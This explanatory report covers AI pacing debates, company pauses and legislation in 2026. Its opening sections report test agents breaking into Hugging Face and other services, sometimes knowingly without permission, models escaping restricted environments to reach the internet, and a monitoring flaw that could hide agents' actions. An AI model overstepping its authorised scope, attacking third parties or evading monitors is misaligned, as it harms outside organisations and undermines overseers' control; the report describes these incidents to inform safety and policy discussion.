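In the tests, each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers on other companies' computers. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and ran code on dozens of its servers over the next few days. METR, which investigated with the safety group Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four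 other services.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the next day the company connected the attack to its own agents. It told the public on 21 July.

The agents gained nothing from the attack. Most already had the flag, but they had read online that the scoring also checked how a solver had obtained it, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do. Some agents reasoned that they probably had no permission to attack Hugging Face. One paused for that reason until another posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline.

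OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It was also a test of the six methods, and several would have failed it:

- Delayed release would have made no difference, because the main model was never meant for release.
- A compute ceiling that allowed models of the existing size would have allowed this one, which was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI already sold.
- A checkpoint requires tests of dangerous abilities, and the agents escaped during such a test.
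- Limits on AI-run research would not have covered agents that were taking a test.

If a ban on training new frontier models had begun before May, it would have prevented most of the attack, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private data. OpenAI might have been able to prevent the attack without a ban. Somebody there saw the warning signs more than six weeks before the break-in, and the company could have stopped the runs until it understood them.

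### What stopped and what restarted

OpenAI paused work several times after the attack. It gained a second reason to pause on 7 August, when it determined that Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level of danger in its safety policy, for cyberattacks. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, and on 31 August it described the pauses it had made. The table combines OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) with later announcements and news reports.

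| Company | What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From July, frontier models in research clusters running code or using tools with internet access | Restarted one workload at a time, with many Astra workloads still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Restarted after two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Went ahead from 28 August |
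| Anthropic | External cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement-learning environments | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI | From 20 September, training of its most capable models | Restarted on 1 October |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

Smaller training runs and tests continued throughout August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke at a briefing that month of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to prepare for the same developments outside the company. As a new precaution, OpenAI now monitors its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests, and estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute needed for the monitored work. If monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to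 show that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to stop the work.

The September pause followed another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The company said these agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped and reached the live internet, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and restarted training after 11 days. It found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

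OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood had reported weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. OpenAI ended the pause when it was satisfied, and outsiders had no chance to object before training resumed.

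Even if all of OpenAI's progress had stopped for the two weeks in the summer and the 11 days in September, it would have lost only about 1.1 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the recent pace of 16 points a year. The pauses also did OpenAI little visible harm. It released GPT-6 in early September, soon after the first pauses, and its share of business spending on OpenRouter then rose sharply. This is evidence against the claim that no company can stop without serious harm to its business, but only for stops of a few weeks.

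Shelving a product is a larger sacrifice. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI went on to release GPT-6.2 later in the year.

### Promises with exceptions

Both companies' written policies on when to hold back have an exception for competition. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

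In April 2025, OpenAI added its exception to its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it judged Astra's abilities. The exception allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make the exception narrower than critics sometimes suggest. But if two developers each promised to stay slightly more careful than the other, one lapse could still lead both to lower their standards step by step.

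Such exceptions weaken a promise most when two companies are close together, which is also when the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model takes the fewest precautions. A company with a long lead can keep its pledge without giving up much. But the exceptions do not force anyone to race. OpenAI paused twice in 2026 while Anthropic was close to it in the race, and neither pause depended on a written promise about rivals. A commitment would be more useful to competitors if the company specified in advance what would trigger a stop and who would decide when it ended.

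### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

In late July more than 1,300 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of AI companies who wanted the world to be able "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages in support. In Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement*, writers from the Institute for Progress identified three claims in the letter: that companies were close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that an option to slow it down was a good response.

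Having the option to slow down doesn't commit anyone to using it, so someone who doubts the first claim can still want the option. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the letter's opponents in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. They say they want AI to go fast, but the progress they have in mind, though very fast by historical standards, is "not all that fast". A limit that prevented only runaway acceleration might not affect the future they want.

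Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had come to believe that AI was advancing "drastically faster" because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to only the first step. Amodei thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them for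 this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With today's models, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, liked parts of Amodei's diagnosis but not his plan. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish the bank. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* he adds that Anthropic was winning the race it complained about and preparing to sell shares. Thompson (2026) says in *Frontier Overhangs* that the call for pacing may be sincere but would also benefit the leading laboratories strategically.

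Evaluators that cannot punish companies can still be useful, because they can tell the public things it would not otherwise know. However, they depend on others to act on that information. METR's November report on Anthropic informed the public in this way, but no law required the company to slow down in response.

In November, Amodei partly answered Karpf in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes a five-part law: risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits that would prevent AI from improving itself without people, and pacing of the frontier in general. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

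This reflects Amodei's hope that a leading company can set an example and draw others into a "race to the top" on safety. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also draws them into a race to superintelligence. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully.

### Pacing as too little, and as a way to go faster

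PauseAI's American branch wants to pause AI development before deciding anything else. Its founder, Holly Elmore, told Liron Shapira on his podcast *Doom Debates* that a pause is "what should precede any next step". She compares continuing without one to making a problem worse before working out a plan. In her view, a pause gives the public time to choose a solution democratically, without committing anyone to a particular one. By that standard, pacing gets the order wrong, because companies keep building more capable systems while they look for ways to control them.

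Amodei would answer that researchers need capable models to study. But they would still have today's models during a pause, and he calls those models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, researchers could learn a great deal from them before needing the next ones. Pacing is the better choice if researchers would soon run out of things to learn from today's models, or if slowing down is politically possible but a pause is not.

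Some people support pacing because they want AI to advance quickly. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, puts the idea in a subtitle as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a military saying about people who hurry, make mistakes and lose more time than they saved. Leicht describes how this could happen to the AI industry. He writes that the worst outcome for a techno-optimist is a crackdown in which the government comes close to nationalising AI or decides who may build and use it. He thinks this is most likely if AI advances so fast that politicians panic, so a slower pace might protect the industry.

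Whether that works depends on how likely a crackdown is. If pacing slowed progress by 20 per cent for five years, developers would lose 12 months of progress. If full speed carried a 40 per cent chance of a three-year shutdown, the expected loss would be 14.4 months. Pacing would be faster overall if it eliminated that risk, but not if it only halved it, because it would then prevent 7.2 months of expected delay while adding 12. To favour pacing on these grounds, an accelerationist has to believe both that a crackdown is fairly likely and that pacing would remove most of that risk. Serious accidents could trigger a crackdown, so the argument becomes stronger after events like the attack on Hugging Face.

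### Chips that pile up during a slowdown

A common objection to any limit on training is that it would lead to a sudden jump when it ended, because companies would keep buying chips during the limit and could then use them all at once. This problem is called a *compute overhang*. If the compute available for training grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25-fold during a two-year cap. The first training run after the cap could be about six times as large as the last one before it, with no intermediate models to show people what was coming.

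In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace lists a related objection from people who think that faster work on AI now makes progress smoother, and that smoothness matters more for safety than extra years. Leicht similarly objects that a pause would let AI progress resume later from a worse position.

The size of the jump would depend on how much ability improves with compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 6.5 points on the Epoch index. More compute has roughly the same effect as more efficient use of it, so 6.25 times as much compute would add about 12 points, or about nine months of progress at the recent pace. The table applies the same calculation to other two-year limits.

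| During the two years | Stored factor | Jump in index points when the limit ends |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year under a fixed ceiling | 6.3 | 12 |
| Companies buy fewer chips, and compute grows 1.5-fold a year | 2.3 | 5 |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year and the ceiling doubles each year | 1.6 | 3 |
| Training stops completely, while chips and better methods both pile up | 50 | 25 |

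The second row shows the effect of weaker demand. A company that cannot use more chips for training has less reason to buy them. Customer demand and long contracts would keep some purchases going, but research takes most of Anthropic's compute, so a cap on training would probably remove much of the reason to expand.

In the third row the ceiling rises, so less unused compute accumulates. Regulators could also end a fixed cap gradually. After a two-year freeze, they could release the stored compute over three years by raising the ceiling 4.6-fold a year, assuming the supply of chips kept growing. That is slightly slower than the fivefold yearly growth Epoch AI found in the largest training runs over the longer term, so the catch-up would be no more abrupt than ordinary progress has been.

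The objection is strongest for the complete halt in the last row. Under a ceiling, developers can use better methods in permitted runs, and people see the results. In a complete halt, researchers might keep finding better methods without training anything with them, and a gain of 25 points could arrive within months of the halt ending. Developers would need some of those months to get a larger run working, because the stored chips would allow one about six times as large as any before it, and OpenAI had trouble when GPT-4.5 outgrew a single cluster. Fewer new methods would also accumulate if the halt restricted experiments as well as final runs.

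Even a large jump could be worth accepting if safety researchers learned more in the two years than they would have from the skipped intermediate models. The overhang is also a weak argument against brief stops like OpenAI's, because by the same arithmetic an 11-day pause adds less than 3 per cent more compute.

### The doomed climber

Three philosophers have made a more general case that precautions can backfire. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not save her. Giving it to her would be wrong, because a fall from higher up might kill her. They argue that AI safety measures could work in the same way:

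1. AI will at some point fail badly. (They suggest counting events that directly kill at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a conclusion hardly anyone will accept. They challenge readers to say which premise is false.

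An optimist can reject the first premise. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance that one ever happens is only about 19 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so steadily, because every safeguard relies on fallible people and devices, and each step closer to perfection is harder than the last, while doing damage takes no precision. If the yearly chance never fell below 1 per cent, the chance of a catastrophe within a century would be at least 63 per cent.

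The third premise has a different weakness because it concerns only the *first* failure. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. If the village is saved, the first successful attack is the larger one on the town, but fewer people die overall. They accept that total harm matters most, but reply that nobody can be sure the later disasters are coming anyway, and that a small early disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one.

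The events of 2026 fit that reply. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and did little economic damage, but it led OpenAI to stop training and helped persuade Amodei that the industry had to slow down. A more carefully supervised model might have caused no alarm until it was capable of something worse. Still, it would be reckless to leave AI unsafe deliberately in the hope that a harmless accident will teach people caution, because nobody can control how much harm an accident will do.

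Slowing AI development differs from adding safeguards, which can delay a disaster until AI is more powerful. Suppose AI's power grows by one unit a year and a disaster is due after five years. Better safeguards postpone it to the tenth year, when AI has ten units of power instead of five. If developers also work at half speed, AI has only five units when the disaster comes, and people have had five more years to prevent it. The argument that safety work can make a disaster worse therefore applies most strongly to work that lets companies keep racing. Accelerationists can use it to criticise the laboratories' safety teams, but it gives them no reason to build faster. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that those who accept it might have to consider restricting hardware or banning some kinds of AI research.

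## Money, votes and law in the contest over pace

A company can pause its own work, but only a government can make every developer in a country slow down. Accelerationists acted on this early, trying in 2025 to stop American states from regulating AI. The two sides together put more than $100 million into the 2026 elections. By December of that year, voters sympathized with the safety-focused side, but hardly any laws in force limited how fast a company could build AI.

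### The accelerationist advance in Washington

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. In July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which presents AI as a race the United States has to win. Its more than 90 recommendations include faster permits for data centres, support for open-weight models and exports of American AI. It also advises agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funding. To address some of the dangers, the plan recommends testing frontier models for national security risks and funding research into how they work, but nothing in it would delay a model.

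Congress had passed no general AI law, so state laws were the main obstacle. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025), but failed.

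Supporters of *pre-emption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws, say companies cannot follow 50 different rulebooks. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the CCIA, a trade group for technology companies. The group also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which depends on the group's own assumptions about growth.

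On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from leftover money in a federal broadband programme. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) pointed out at the time (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). To override one, the administration needs a judge to rule that it conflicts with federal law, or Congress to pass a new law that overrides it.

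A lawsuit can still put pressure on a state. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems, and both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to notify people. EPIC complained that the new law dropped important testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have caused the change, because the governor had doubts about the original law from the time he signed it.

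In October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. The Justice Department then announced its own task force, whose work includes that of the group that challenges state laws. The task force's duties include advising on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

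The names of these bodies can be misleading. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), Trump has ordered federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", partly to improve its reputation with voters. Safety advocates use the word for AI far beyond human ability, so the administration and the people who want to ban superintelligence mean different things by it.

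Leicht, in *Failing the Future*, judged in April 2026 that the accelerationists had achieved only a draw, with no ban on state laws and no substantial federal regulation. He thought this a poor result for a movement whose allies held the White House and both houses of Congress. He wrote that accelerationists, by arguing only that no law was needed, were leaving others to write the laws that would eventually pass.

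### How the super PACs work

Accelerationists also tried to influence who sat in Congress through *super PACs*, committees that can raise unlimited sums from people and companies to spend on advertising for or against candidates, but cannot give candidates money or coordinate the advertising with them. The model was Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 it spent heavily to defeat a few critics and spent smaller amounts supporting likely winners in both parties. If this strategy works, it influences far more politicians than the super PAC spends money on, because others avoid the subject for fear of being targeted next.

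Leading the Future began in August 2025 and wants light federal rules that override state laws. Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Each network has one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats. The table's figures come from a Bloomberg report published two days after the election and carried by NDTV Profit. The donor details come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

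| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One light national rulebook | Stricter safeguards |
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

Amodei gave $1 million himself. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. The condition restricts less than it seems to, because a donation that covers a group's other costs frees other donors' money for campaigning.

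The spending totals are uncertain. Molly White counted $79 million from all AI super PACs, well below $117 million, the sum of Bloomberg's two figures. Her tracker covers only House and Senate races, while Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on Florida's governor's race. Public First's total is self-reported. Neither fact clearly accounts for the whole gap.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

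The networks' biggest fight was over a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on frontier AI, ran and came second. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

Leading the Future had shown that it could help to defeat someone who regulated AI, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who preferred him to Bores were not endorsing faster AI development. Leicht had predicted that people would argue endlessly about what the money achieved in this race. Intimidation depends on politicians believing that the money decided the result, and this result had several other possible explanations.

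The network also lost support because of the victory. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Greg Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What the midterms showed

Leading the Future won 85 per cent of its races in November and Public First won 59 per cent, but these rates are a poor measure of either network's influence. Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were expected to win. A network that backed 40 candidates with a 97 per cent chance each and eight with an even chance would expect about 43 winners out of 48, even if its advertising changed no votes.

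Contested seats are a better test, but the networks largely avoided them in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", beat her in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

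In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted 12 competitive races with a result by the next morning and found that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine. But the crypto industry supplied $64 million of that money for a single Senate race in Ohio, so the count is better evidence about crypto money than about AI money. Public First also had losses, including one in Alabama, where it spent $960,000 to help a Republican win a primary. He then lost to a Democrat, even though the legislature had redrawn the district to favour Republicans.

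Both networks claimed success. Leading the Future could point to 41 new or returning members of Congress who might give it access. Public First could point to Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, incoming House members who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado. Its co-founder Brad Carson called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". These claims are compatible because Leading the Future needs access to lawmakers to block laws, while Public First needs sponsors and votes to pass them.

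Leading the Future may gain less from access to politicians than it hoped. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails on AI after winning. Byron Donalds, the Republican it supported for governor of Florida, endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Midterm voters usually turn against the president's party, and this time they did so almost everywhere, which makes the effect of AI hard to isolate. Most Republicans in close races lost, no matter which AI network had backed them. If, for example, Democrats gained 6 points nationally and a Democrat who attacked data centres gained 7, the extra point might equally come from AI, a weak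 opponent or a local factory closure.

*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes several people who credit AI with a large role. Some, such as Bores and the founder of another pro-regulation super PAC, had an interest in saying so. The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes is more persuasive because she had no such interest. She said the message about beating China "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to".

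### What voters said about AI

In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a finding that 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That makes AI hard for politicians to ignore. But voters can call many issues major factors, and the question combined AI with data centres, so voters worried about electricity bills would give the same answer as those worried about extinction. A person who expects AI to do harm may want protection from deepfakes or job losses without having a view on how large training runs should be.

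These results nevertheless weaken one accelerationist strategy. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear AI money. If he is right, even a well-funded super PAC will struggle to frighten them the way Fairshake's donors wanted to.

### Opposition to data centres

On election day, voters decided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. Other counts differ slightly, but in all of them more than 40 votes or cities favoured restrictions. In Texas and Ohio, where companies are building many data centres, the Democrats Gina Hinojosa and Sherrod Brown campaigned on unease about them and won.

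Most of this opposition concerns electricity prices, water, noise and land. The bills in Congress address the same concerns. One would make data centres pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need, and another would tie their tax breaks to efficiency. William Lawrence, a new Democratic member from Michigan, both campaigned against a local data centre and called for a pause in AI development.

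The pause on grid approvals in Texas can delay a data centre that already has land, money and chips, even if nobody involved has thought about superintelligence. But such delays may slow AI only slightly. If developers have 100 units of compute and plan to have 250 a year later, and local opposition delays a fifth of the new capacity, they will have 220 units instead. At the same rate of growth, they will reach 250 less than two months late.

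Opposition to data centres is also poorly targeted at the dangers that worry safety advocates. It delays a data centre for hospital records as readily as one for frontier training, and developers can still use the chips they already have for larger training runs. A company refused permission in one county can build in another or go abroad. Opposition would slow AI much more if large states and the federal government adopted it. Bernie Sanders wants a national moratorium on new data centres, but Congress has shown more interest in managing the boom than in stopping it. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect households from the energy costs of data centres. If the changes speed up permits, the bill could bring more compute sooner while removing one reason to object.

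### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The law does not require anyone to stop training or to withhold a dangerous model.

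The law can make a company's promise to stop enforceable, because the state can fine a large developer that breaks its published plan, but this also gives companies a reason to promise less. The fine is also small. It is up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

Earlier versions of such laws would have gone further, with provisions that could have kept a model off the market. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill by Wiener that barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025 as part of the RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's enacted law.

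The European Union has stronger powers under its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which GPT-4 probably exceeded in 2023. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, testing models itself, and requiring companies to restrict or withdraw them in the EU. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its previous year's worldwide revenue. For Anthropic, that limit would have been no more than about $138 million in 2026, but it will be at least $1 billion in 2027 because the company's revenue has grown so much.

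A developer would lose customers if its model were withdrawn from the European market, so the threat of withdrawal could lead it to test a model for longer. After a withdrawal, the developer could still train its next model in Texas and use the withdrawn one in its own research.

| Measure | Legally binding? | What it mainly requires | Can it limit pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier law | Yes | Published safety plans and incident reports | Only if a company's own plan says so |
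| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Much the same, with reports within 72 hours | Only if a company's own plan says so |
| Illinois's laws on AI in hiring and therapy | Yes | No discrimination in hiring, no therapy by AI alone | No, they cover particular uses |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | It can delay or end sales in the EU |
| White House accord | No | Internal controls and outside auditors | No |
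| US–China dialogue | No | Warnings about incidents, shared testing methods | No |

Disclosure can still affect pace indirectly, if it alarms customers, investors or legislators enough to make them act.

### The White House accord

At the end of September, Trump and the leading American AI companies signed a self-regulation accord, which he called morally binding. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised strong internal controls, teams to run them, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams.

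Deadlines for the promises were set on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by the end of 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it will monitor its models for unexpected access to computer systems. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for these controls, and they "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance.

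Monitoring of this kind might have caught OpenAI's agents before they reached Hugging Face, so the accord could make AI safer. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the announced commitments include no penalties and don't require a company to stop, whatever the auditor finds. Accelerationists can therefore accept the accord, which could even speed up development if it prevents accidents that lead to pauses.

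### The talks with China

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 10 November, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

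The two presidents met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the understanding Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. The new agreement restricts how armed forces use AI but has no effect on how capable the next model is.

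At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" and needed careful management, but added, "we oppose any form of globalist regulation". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's calls for international cooperation and open-source AI. Xi isn't proposing a slowdown either, since open models would spread AI faster.

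The talks could still make a later slowdown easier, because officials who already exchange warnings and testing methods could build on those exchanges. But a channel for reporting incidents does not show either country what the other is training.

American export controls could affect the pace more, though mainly China's. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, more than four times the number in the earlier example of a $960 million training run, but none had shipped. Support for tighter controls grew in November, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied the directors. Lau and colleagues report that leaders of both parties in the House favoured adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban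 sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them. This would give American companies a longer lead, which they could use to take more care or to stay further ahead.

### Calls to prohibit superintelligence

On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it. More than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government said a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

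The bill defines superintelligence by what it could do. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers an AI system able to seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. Nobody could be sure a system met this test until it existed, and by then a ban might come too late. The bill therefore also lets the government monitor and restrict "precursors", resources that could help someone build such a system. This power could slow AI development, depending on how ministers used it. The effect would be more than symbolic because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

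The House of Commons scheduled the next debate on the bill for 13 November, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said the bill was unlikely to get much further. LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns* reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has made a more modest demand, for a general AI law and a single regulator. Sobel also chairs that committee, so its report is not independent support for his campaign.

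In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's Andrea Miotti argues that slowing the path to superintelligence "would do nothing" about the threat, and that development of other AI should continue for defence, science and the economy. His conclusion about slowing follows if nobody can ever make superintelligence safe, but if research can reduce the danger, a country that cannot get an international ban would still gain something from a slower pace.

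The American equivalent is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) treats the two bills as part of the same push. The American bill would also pause advanced AI development until Congress had created a federal agency to regulate it. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to switch it off. Today's models already speed up research and have broken into other companies' computers, so the ban could cover systems already in use if meeting one or two criteria were enough. Developers would argue over each test if a system had to meet all of them.

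### What the new Congress could pass

The FRONTIER Act, written by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is the bill with the best claim to bipartisan support. It would require developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to undergo independent audits, conduct continuing safety assessments and report incidents. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a June draft would have blocked state laws for three years, and that a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, dislikes the three-year block because "three years is a lifetime in AI," as he said in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

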